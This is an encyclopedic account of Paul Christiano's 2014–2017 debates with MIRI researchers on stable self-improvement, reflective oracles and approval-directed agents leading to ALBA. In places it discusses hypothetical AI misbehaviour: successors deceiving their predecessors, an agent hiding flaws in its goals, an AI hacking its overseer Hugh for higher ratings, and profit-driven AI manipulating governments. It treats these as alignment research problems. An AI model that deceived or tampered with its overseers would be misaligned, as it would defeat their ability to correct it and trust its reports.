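# Paul Christiano's exchanges with MIRI researchers on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

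## The forum, MIRI's research programme and Christiano's early doubts (2014–2015)

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a small website for mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it from late 2014 until 2018. Its contributors worked on what most researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the developers. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early contributor. He did mathematical work with MIRI researchers but doubted that some of their central problems needed solving before human-level AI arrived. An exchange about those doubts in November 2014 concerned AI systems that rewrite themselves.

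### The forum and its contributors

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI opened the site before it had a name. In *Welcome!*, Fallenstein (2014) wrote that anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post or comment, and that outsiders would probably have to wait until early 2015. Many of the first users knew each other from a closed email group on decision theory, or from LessWrong, a group blog where this kind of research had never quite been on topic.

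MIRI publicly launched the forum on 18 March 2015, under the name it kept. Newcomers still could not post directly, but they could sign in with a Facebook account and submit a link to something they had published elsewhere. Only full members could see the link until it received enough "Likes" from members to become visible to everyone. The administrators gave posting rights to people who had linked to good work of their own.

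In *Welcome, new contributors!*, Patrick LaVictoire (2015) listed the forum's topics as decision theory, reasoning about mathematics under uncertainty, AI systems that can model themselves, systems that accept correction, self-trust, and the learning of human values. Effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" were off topic, as were general advances in machine learning unless a contributor applied them directly to one of these subjects. This restriction was awkward for Christiano, whose own proposals started from ordinary machine learning. The AI Alignment Forum, which had a wider scope, replaced the IAFF in 2018. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates its beta version to 10 July and its official launch to 29 October.

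Christiano still gave UC Berkeley as his affiliation in June 2016, on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI. He was already familiar with MIRI's mathematics. In 2014 MIRI had published his technical report on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and he had written a paper with Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code.

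MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote the institute's technical agenda, and Soares became executive director later in 2015. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took part in the 2014 exchange only through Fallenstein's accounts of conversations with him. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, became Christiano's most persistent critic on the forum in the following years.

### What MIRI was studying, and why

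Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. The first question had produced the most problems that anyone could work on at the time, and research on it came to be known as highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The programme as a whole took the name "agent foundations" from a revised version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

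The authors did not think testing would be enough. One of their examples was an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter-than-human system would have many more options of this kind, so they wanted a formal account of why it should behave well outside the tests.

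Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No real program can do this, but a designer who understands the ideal can judge how well a shortcut approximates it. Edgar Allan Poe reasoned carefully about chess machines in 1836, but he lacked this idea and wrongly concluded that they were impossible, since the position on the board does not determine the next move.

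Three of their topics bear on the disagreement with Christiano:

- **Logical uncertainty.** Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Real reasoners do not. Someone may have the full plans of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still not know which chute, because working it out takes too long. Any practical AI is in this position about mathematics and about the behaviour of software, its own included.
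- **Decision theory.** Suppose that a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the two programs are bound to move alike. A better theory has to make sense of what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it in fact does not do.
- **Self-trust**, which the agenda called Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds.

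The simplest general argument for trusting a successor agent fails because of Löb's theorem. Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and acts only when T proves the action safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent would like to argue that the successor will act only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves is true, and therefore that everything the successor does will be safe. But a consistent T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. If T proved this conditional for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent T can prove the conditional only for statements it can also prove directly, so the agent would have to check the successor's actions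 one by one, which it cannot do. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Partial workarounds existed, but LaVictoire noted that one of them allowed an agent to put off acting indefinitely.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would have to use probabilities rather than rely only on formal proofs, but similar obstacles had already turned up in early probabilistic logics. They also expected an AI to seek something close to formal verification for its riskiest decisions, as human engineers do for autopilot software. An earlier post on the problem, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, made a more modest case, granting that success with the formal problem might not carry over to realistic self-modifying AI, "but every line of investigation has to start somewhere".

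### Christiano's essay on stable self-improvement

Christiano thought this line of research had started in the wrong place. He had posted his reasons on the forum, under the title "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", by 21 November 2014, when Fallenstein replied in a forum post and apologised for the delay. MIRI listed the essay in March 2015 among the articles already on the site. Christiano also published it on his blog about AI control, his term at the time for alignment, and a copy of the blog version survives on Arbital as *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

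The main argument starts with an agent A that shares our preferences, represented by a utility function U, and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. A considers an outcome in which some agent B exists, where B might be a new design or a modified version of A. The value of that outcome is the expected value of U given that B exists. A has to estimate this quantity like any other, so by assumption it will not predictably set the value too high or too low. If B also maximises U, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good. A never needs a proof that B's reasoning is sound.

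Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem of stable self-improvement anyway on the way to human-level AI, since it is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. If they did not, he thought they could probably leave it safely to a human-level AI. He preferred to work on other parts of the safety problem.

The first objection he considered is that self-modification demands very high confidence, because small risks add up when each AI in a long chain designs the next. Christiano was not worried that an AI might be careless, because an agent with our values and well-calibrated beliefs would trade off speed and reliability as we would want. He gave more space to the danger that a properly cautious AI might refuse so many changes that it falls behind competitors who let their systems' values drift. But an AI with human-level reasoning is also human-level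 at engineering reliable systems, and Christiano's essay gives several reasons to expect that people would save little time by doing the work in advance.

One of them is arithmetic. A 30% gain in efficiency is fairly small for a significant software change, yet ten such gains multiply efficiency by 1.3 to the power of ten, or about 13.8. An AI that has become 13 times better at designing AI has made the earlier design work obsolete, so talk of "billions" of changes is misleading, and the real number is at most in the tens. If every change carried an independent 1% risk of corrupting the system's goals, the goals would survive ten changes about 90% of the time, and a thousand changes almost never. Developers can also save up small changes for a single, well-tested release without losing much speed. Waiting for a full 30% improvement slows them, at worst, to 1/1.3 of the possible speed, a loss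 of about 23%.

He also thought the dangerous kind of bug was unlikely, because it would have to leave the program working almost exactly as intended, change what the program optimises, and then stay hidden. Older versions could watch their successors, and an overseer could presumably monitor the calculation by which a system decides to deceive. Software tends to fail in such precise and harmful ways when an adversary is searching for weaknesses, and Christiano saw no real adversary in AI design. These were intuitions that had not been tested by experiment, and he invited argument on the last point.

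A second objection is that nobody can outsource standards of reasoning. If the designers leave out a valid pattern of inference, the first AI will treat it as an error and build successors that also reject it, making the mistake permanent. Christiano replied that an effective predictor provisionally accepts whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, whether they are laws of nature or laws of arithmetic. Humans seem to have acquired their logic this way. Natural selection produced human brains without reasoning logically, and people trust themselves, so far as they do, because of their track record rather than an axiom.

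He used the same idea to answer the Löbian obstacle. An agent should treat its own past judgements as it treats the views of wise peers, as strong evidence that new facts can overturn. Suppose X is the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." An agent that discovers it has been giving X a probability of 49% changes its mind and starts believing X. This works because the agent revises its beliefs over time, so it doesn't help a theory that needs one fixed set of probabilities. (Reflective oracles, which Christiano developed with MIRI researchers, handle such sentences by randomising.) Christiano admitted that he could not explain how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. He thought this was a good question, but that answering it required quite different techniques from MIRI's.

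### Fallenstein's reply and the case for starting early

The essay changed Fallenstein's mind about a lot. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein (2014) accepted that a human-level "seed" agent might go through ten or twenty improvements of 30% each, with every version monitoring the next, and end up 13 or 190 times more capable and still aligned. It could then work out a way of reasoning reliable enough for an intelligence explosion, the rapid, runaway self-improvement that MIRI expected. Fallenstein's one condition was that the seed must have a clean design that its makers understand. Otherwise, an older version could not be confident of catching a successor that was planning to deceive it.

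It was still unclear how anyone could know that the seed agent fitted Christiano's description. Someone would have to establish that it was pursuing the goals its makers had given it, and that its reasoning would hold up on problems unlike any in the tests. By Fallenstein's account, Yudkowsky worried mostly about the goals. He was at first fairly relaxed about the reasoning, because he expected the agent's thinking to survive an intelligence explosion if top mathematicians judged fifty of its theorems correct and insightful. Fallenstein was not so sure, because proving theorems does not test what an agent does when its basic picture of the world turns out to be wrong, and nobody can run a hundred intelligence explosions to see how often it fails. Very clever humans do cope with strange new situations, but natural selection is good at producing robust creatures, and an engineered mind might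 not be as robust.

In the comments, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the goals were the main difficulty, but doubted that research on stable self-modification did much to solve it. Fallenstein's worries about untested reasoning seemed to him to come down to whether the system predicts the world well, including the behaviour of the AIs it builds. He saw no special role for formal proof. Fallenstein then passed on another of Yudkowsky's reasons, that programmers would probably use low-level self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, much as they already use compilers. Fallenstein did not think this supported MIRI's current work either, because a small protected layer that only humans can modify would probably handle such cases.

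Christiano had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. It assumes a human-level agent that people have good reason to trust. MIRI's researchers largely accepted that his conclusion follows from this assumption, and their remaining doubts were about the assumption itself. The Löbian obstacle is at best indirectly relevant to getting such an agent. As a result, Fallenstein planned to look at a wider range of approaches to self-improvement while keeping some work on formal proof.

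The agenda makes a broader case against delegation. In its first version, Soares and Fallenstein asked why people should not build a system that makes "good enough" decisions, confine it to areas where they trust it, and let it develop a better decision theory. They answered that people knew too little even for this indirect approach. An AI has its own reasons to improve its eyesight, so that task is safe to delegate, but people can't safely delegate the problem of manipulative AI to an AI that has an incentive to manipulate. It is also risky to delegate a task before understanding it. People who know probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but without the theory they could only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have trouble judging the answer. The question remains open, and Carlsmith discussed it at length in 2025 in *Can we safely automate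 alignment research?*

In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein conceded Christiano's central point about self-improvement, which was that an agent that reasons perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They still thought it prudent to check this case separately, because human designers make mistakes and so much depends on it. They also granted that work done decades ahead might prove irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was the much larger risk. The revision is a little more guarded than the original, asking only for "certain theoretical insights" where the first version insisted that in safety-critical applications "the theory come first".

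## Reflective oracles: the joint work of 2014–2015

Christiano did not think the problem of self-trust had to be solved in advance, but he worked with MIRI's researchers on the closely related problem of how a program can predict a world that contains other programs as powerful as itself. Their answer was the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

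### Programs that predict each other

No program can correctly predict the output of every program, because a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Two programs also cannot predict each other by simulation, because if each runs the other, neither ever finishes. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, cannot in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

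Game theorists meet this problem in Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other, no outcome is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the other's choice and switched. The standard solution is to let players randomise. When both flip fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing only their own strategy.

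However, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) pointed out in *Reflective Oracles* that this solution treats players as special objects. Anyone describing a game has to list its players, but in the real world a player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud. They wanted an agent that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment.

### From a reflection principle to an oracle

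The idea grew out of earlier work by Christiano on logic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that an expressive formal language cannot contain its own definition of truth. Christiano's proposal was that it might still contain its own probability function. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence φ, and let the language include a symbol for P, so that sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Christiano's reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

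if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily of their exact values. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrated this with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system assigned it 29%, the principle would make the system certain that the figure was below 30%, and so that the statement was true. If it assigned 31%, it would have to be certain that the statement was false. At exactly 30% there is no contradiction. The system is certain that the figure lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.01%, and assigns a 30% chance that it is very slightly under 30%.

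According to Yudkowsky, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where participants proved that one version after another would not work. A version that seemed to work emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Their proof showed that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved.

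Fallenstein (2014) took the next step in *Topological truth predicates*, posted on the IAFF on 15 November 2014, six days before Fallenstein's reply to the essay on self-improvement. The post named Christiano's principle and the randomised strategies of game theory as main inspirations. The aim was to repair AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which cannot consider worlds that contain other AIXIs. Fallenstein defined a function of two sentences that cannot both be true and that satisfy a topological condition. Its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is. An agent can compare two actions by applying the function to the sentences "the first action is better" and "the second action is better", and it is free to randomise when the actions are equally good.

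Christiano liked the model but commented that few people could follow it in this form, which relied on advanced set theory. He suggested using programs instead of sentences. He had discussed such a version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013, worked it out with Taylor that April after a MIRI workshop, and had just found it again in his old emails. In that version, the oracle estimates the probability that a program outputs 1, with no restriction on how it treats the chance that the program never halts.

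Fallenstein took up the suggestion in a second forum post, which used an oracle that only compares the probability to a chosen threshold. In the comments, Taylor showed that for a finite set of programs that always halt, finding the oracle's answers amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with one player per question. Fallenstein objected that this construction worked only if a program that repeated a question got the same answer each time. If answers were correlated, a player in Matching Pennies could ask the oracle its opponent's question, see the opponent's move and win every time. The 2015 paper contains a repaired construction, in which extra players imitate the original ones and so supply independent answers.

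MIRI released the paper in April 2015. In a 2016 announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute credited the formalism to Taylor and Fallenstein, but the forum comments show that Christiano also contributed substantially to it.

### Definition and existence

Let M be a program that can flip coins and query an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1, and the oracle answers 1 or 0. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every M and p:

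- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

In all other cases the oracle may randomise its answer in any proportion. The probabilities in the two conditions are M's output probabilities when it runs with O itself, and separate calls to the oracle are independent. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle may randomise only when p is exactly the probability of a 1. If M may run forever, the oracle can randomise over a range of p. For example, if M outputs 1 half of the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time, and runs forever otherwise, the oracle has to answer 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 for p above 0.8, and may randomise in between.

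Take a program M that queries the oracle about (M, 0.7) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.7, the oracle would always have to answer 1. Then q would be 1 and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than 0.7, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and M would always output 1, again a contradiction. Hence 1 − q is exactly 0.7, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3.

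The existence proof in the 2015 paper shows that the oracle can satisfy all such constraints at once. Imagine an infinite table of guesses. For each program M it contains a number eval(M), the guessed probability that M outputs 1, and for each query a number query(M, p), the guessed probability that the oracle answers 1. A rule revises the table as follows:

1. To revise eval(M), follow M for a single step. If M halts, the new value is 1 or 0, according to its output. If M flips a coin, the new value is the average of the eval entries for the two states that M might be in next, weighted by their probabilities. If M queries the oracle, the corresponding query entry supplies the weights.
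2. To revise query(M, p), write 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.

Because of the last clause, a table can have many permitted revisions. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is one of its own permitted revisions. (The theorem requires, among other things, that the permitted revisions of any table form a closed, convex set, and they do.) In such a table, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. The query entries therefore describe a reflective oracle. Randomisation is essential because if the rule allowed only 0 and 1, the entries for the program in the example above would flip back and forth forever.

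### How agents with an oracle come to play Nash equilibria

Consider an agent with two actions, 1 and 0, and a utility function u that assigns every outcome a number from 0 to 1. The agent has a program W(a) that models what would happen if it took action a. It cannot choose by running W many times and averaging the results, because W may contain other agents that are trying to do the same. Instead it writes a test program E, which outputs 1 with probability

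(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and takes whichever action the oracle returns for the query (E, 1/2). E outputs 1 more than half of the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The oracle's answer is therefore always a best action, and it can be random only if the two actions tie.

If several of these agents share a world and an oracle, each plays a best response to what the others do, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

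Here is an example with two actions, H and T. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays H** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays T** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |

Let row play H with probability x and column play H with probability y, and let H be action 1 for both. Row's expected payoff is y from H and 0.5(1 − y) from T, so its test program outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75y. Column's expected payoff is 1 − x from H and x from T, so its test program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

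If y were greater than 1/3, row's test program would output 1 more than half of the time, so row would always play H. Column would respond by always playing T, making y 0. If y were less than 1/3, row would always play T and column would always play H, making y 1. So y must be 1/3. Column is then randomising, which the oracle allows only if column's test program outputs 1 exactly half of the time, so x is 1/2. The oracle therefore returns 1 with probability 1/2 on row's query and 1/3 on column's.

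This game has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. If two players each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, they can both play H, both play T, or both flip coins and match only half of the time. A reflective oracle exists for each of these equilibria, and the definition doesn't favour the better ones, which is a large omission for a theory of how rational agents coordinate. When the forum user cousin_it asked about this in November 2014, Fallenstein replied that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle".

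Fallenstein also confirmed that the agents would defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not recommend this behavior. They defect because they reason causally, and the oracle does not require it. Suppose a program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. If it meets a copy of itself, the probability c that each cooperates satisfies c = ε + (1 − ε)c, so c is 1 and both always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε.

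The result contributes indirectly to safety. It gives MIRI's programme an ideal model of agents that share a world with their equals, much as Shannon gave computer chess an ideal to work from. But the theorem takes the utility function as an input and holds equally for agents with terrible goals. It does not help with giving an AI the right goals, which Christiano considered the main difficulty.

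### The grain of truth problem

The agents in the 2015 paper play a game once and have a model of the world from the start. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* introduced a companion paper on agents that learn. In it, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that can reason about worlds containing other agents like itself.

This led to an older problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayesian updating in an infinitely repeated game will end up close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each initially gives some positive probability to the strategies the others use, a condition known as a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also includes the best responses of players who expect the others to use strategies from that class. In the repeated prisoner's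 dilemma, one small class that works consists of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may no longer be in the class.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) considered the class of everything a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The oracle turns each program's output into a proper probability distribution by reassigning the probability that the program never halts. A weighted mixture of all these distributions is also computable with the oracle. An agent that uses this mixture as its prior has an optimal strategy that is computable with the oracle too, so the agent belongs to the class it is learning about.

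They also found that no ordinary program can calculate the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle, since a program that could do so could look up the answer about itself and then do the opposite with certainty. But some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers. The program builds up a partial oracle one query at a time, rounding its answers more and more finely. At stage k it runs the programs in question for k steps to check for inconsistencies, and it backtracks if it reaches a dead end. It never backtracks to the same stage infinitely often, so every answer converges. This isn't a practical way to make predictions, because there is no way to tell how close the current guesses are.

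A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In Leike and colleagues' Matching Pennies example, one agent always plays heads and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The second could win every round by choosing the right side, but each agent begins with a strong belief that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem by picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their current credence in it, and acting for a time as if it were true. They explore enough that the probability of each being within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the full proofs of the multi-agent results.

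### Work in 2025 and 2026

The announcement of the 2016 result described it as resolving a longstanding open problem, which was slightly premature. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. They prove the missing result for Bayesian players in known repeated games, and extend reflective oracles from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which chooses well by predicting itself and does not need to plan.

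Their history of the problem also corrects *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of agent foundations that credits the 2015 paper with a very general solution. The 2015 paper supplied the oracle but dealt only with one-shot games. The overview does add that models of agents based on reflective oracles "still have several major limitations".

Other researchers have used the oracles for new purposes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them, and a variant called a reflective universal inductor, to learning among several agents. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies prediction without agents. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. If every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the remaining bits follow no computable pattern,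 ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition.

Kusum proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn such partial rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this self-referring hypothesis is already among the predictor's hypotheses. Its total advantage over the predictor, measured by the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to what happens, therefore cannot exceed a fixed bound that depends on the length of the rule's description. Since the two forecasts can differ only on the bits the rule covers, the whole advantage comes from those bits, and the predictor's errors on them must approach zero.

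## From approval-directed agents to ALBA: the proposals and Taylor's critique (2014–2017)

Reflective oracles describe agents whose goals someone has already supplied, but Christiano spent more of these years on how to get an AI to do what people want. He published that work mainly on his own blog. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he listed about forty essays and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from AI. In December 2014 he proposed an AI with no long-term goal of its own. By 2016 he had developed the proposal into ALBA, a scheme for training systems more capable than the people who supervise them.

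### Approval-directed agents

Christiano imagined an overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur can act on these estimates without asking Hugh each time.

Suppose Arthur sees a queen sacrifice in a chess game that wins thirty moves later. A program with the goal of winning would play it, but Arthur plays it only if Hugh, after long thought, would rate it above the other moves. An action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur can't make better decisions than the weaker of the two could.

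Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes in such a system to be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since its makers would otherwise correct it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works without much energy, and Hugh soon notices. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence is wasted, but trial and error can fix this. Arthur can also change its reasoning, its design and even its overseer whenever Hugh would approve, so the designers do not have to settle every hard question in advance.

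Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad the errors are, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is unsure about. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh would give a safe detour 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0. Arthur then takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

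There is also a risk that Arthur will tamper with Hugh. When Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, a hacked Hugh might enter very high ones. In a comment, Christiano separated the ratings that matter, here with made-up values:

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for hacking Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal Hugh** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Hacked Hugh** | 0 | 1 |

AIXI, which maximises its future reward, would hack Hugh, because the hacked rating of 1 is higher than the 0.6 it would get for doing nothing and leaving Hugh normal. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that Hugh will be in the hacked state, and holds it fixed while comparing the actions. Doing nothing then scores 0.6(1 − p) and hacking scores p. At p = 0.01 these are 0.594 and 0.01, so Arthur leaves Hugh alone. But above p = 0.375 hacking scores higher, so if Arthur expects to misbehave, it may do so. Christiano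 thought this version promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

He later wrote of "act-based agents", a broader family that includes systems that do what a person would do or serve a person's short-term preferences. He was optimistic about all of them for much the same reason: an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that its user would object to being killed or manipulated, whereas a detailed specification of human values can go wrong in many more ways.

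### Goals inside the agent

Predicting Hugh's ratings is itself hard. Arthur might choose its calculations because they help it predict well, in which case the approval-directed system would contain a goal-directed one.

Christiano replied that Arthur could also make its internal decisions by approval, performing a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. This might be safer than maximising Hugh's approval of its outward actions alone, because an agent that thinks only in approved ways would not search for bad actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly. Not every step can be chosen this way, since checking whether Hugh approves already requires the computer to move data around. At that level the program simply follows its instructions, as a goal-directed program does.

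The reply works if designers can control how the system makes its internal decisions. Christiano initially doubted that a blind search through possible programs that judged them only by behaviour could produce an approval-directed agent, and he thought AI was unlikely to arrive that way. He later withdrew this conclusion in a note, saying that such a search, or gradient descent (the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks), probably could produce one. He made it his priority either to handle this case or to find out exactly what stood in the way. But training a network to act in approved ways does not determine what the network is internally trying to achieve. Researchers now call this the inner alignment problem, and Christiano's original answer does not solve it.

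### From HCH to ALBA

If Hugh's judgement limits Arthur, Hugh has to improve as Arthur does. A capable enough search could also find actions whose description alone misleads Hugh, so Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the options.

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of a better Hugh. Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. It was Christiano's best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement.

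Nobody can build the infinite version, so a practical one replaces the perfect machine with a learned predictor of what Hugh would say after consulting the same predictor. Such a system can be no more capable than its predictor, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because a more cautious Hugh gets less help from the machine but is more likely to keep it aligned with his interests.

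The practical step is capability amplification. It starts with an agent A and has to produce better decisions than A makes alone, by any means available. A person might split up a problem, hand the parts to many copies of A and combine their answers. The result can be far too slow and expensive for everyday use, which is acceptable because its job is to train something faster. ALBA alternates the two steps:

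1. Hugh trains a weak but fast learner on Hugh's own feedback.
2. Hugh works with many copies of that learner, and together they form a slower but more capable overseer.
3. The team's feedback trains a new fast learner, which is stronger than the old one but still weaker than the team.
4. Hugh works with copies of the new learner, and the process repeats.

The overseer can be slow because it checks only a small share of decisions. It might spend a day on a choice that the learner made in a second. In a forum post of January 2017, Taylor illustrated the potential gain by supposing that X units of labour can oversee X^(3/2) units of AI work. A hundred units of human labour then oversee 1,000 units of work. If that work is used for oversight, it supports about 31,600 units, and another round gives about 5.6 million. The exponent is illustrative, not measured. Any exponent above 1 would give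 runaway growth from this starting point, but the arithmetic assumes that the oversight works at every round.

Most of the argument depends on that assumption, but a group of well-meaning agents can still go wrong together. One agent might decide that a video site should increase its views to earn more, and others might then raise the number by counting every view three times. An unusual input might also make the whole group behave unpredictably. Critics on the forum asked whether "aligned" kept a stable meaning as a system became more capable. Christiano answered that it had at least a superficially plausible one, but agreed that his whole approach might well break down on this point.

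### The case for prosaic AI

On 29 November 2016, Christiano posted *My recent posts* to the forum, summarising a month of his blog essays and asking whether members would rather have a separate link to each (Christiano, 2016). Several of the essays concerned the missing parts of ALBA. Reliability amplification combines agents that are usually right into a group that is almost always right. If each agent is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of five 94.2%, though copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Christiano had already added a version of this to ALBA's public code. Security amplification makes it harder to find inputs that cause bad behaviour. His leading candidate for both security and capability amplification was "meta-execution", in which copies of an agent each handle a small piece of a decision,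 but he said it was totally unclear how well it could work.

The roundup also included his argument for studying prosaic AI first, meaning advanced AI built with roughly existing techniques and no fundamentally new discoveries about intelligence. He put the chance that advanced AI would be built this way at more than 10%, and higher if powerful AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

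He described the danger of an automated company trained to maximise profit through reinforcement learning (trial and error on a reward). While such companies are weak, laws and shareholders can restrain them. As they improve, they might influence governments and manipulate people better than any human firm. Nobody knew how to train them to serve their owners' real interests. Developers could agree to use only weaker, controllable systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

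Christiano thought that waiting for the finished technology would not help much, since prosaic AI by definition involves no big surprises. He gave a rough bound on the value of knowing a missing detail, such as the network's design. If the most likely possibility has a 25% chance of being right, researchers can work on the assumption that it is, so knowing the answer in advance speeds them up at most fourfold.

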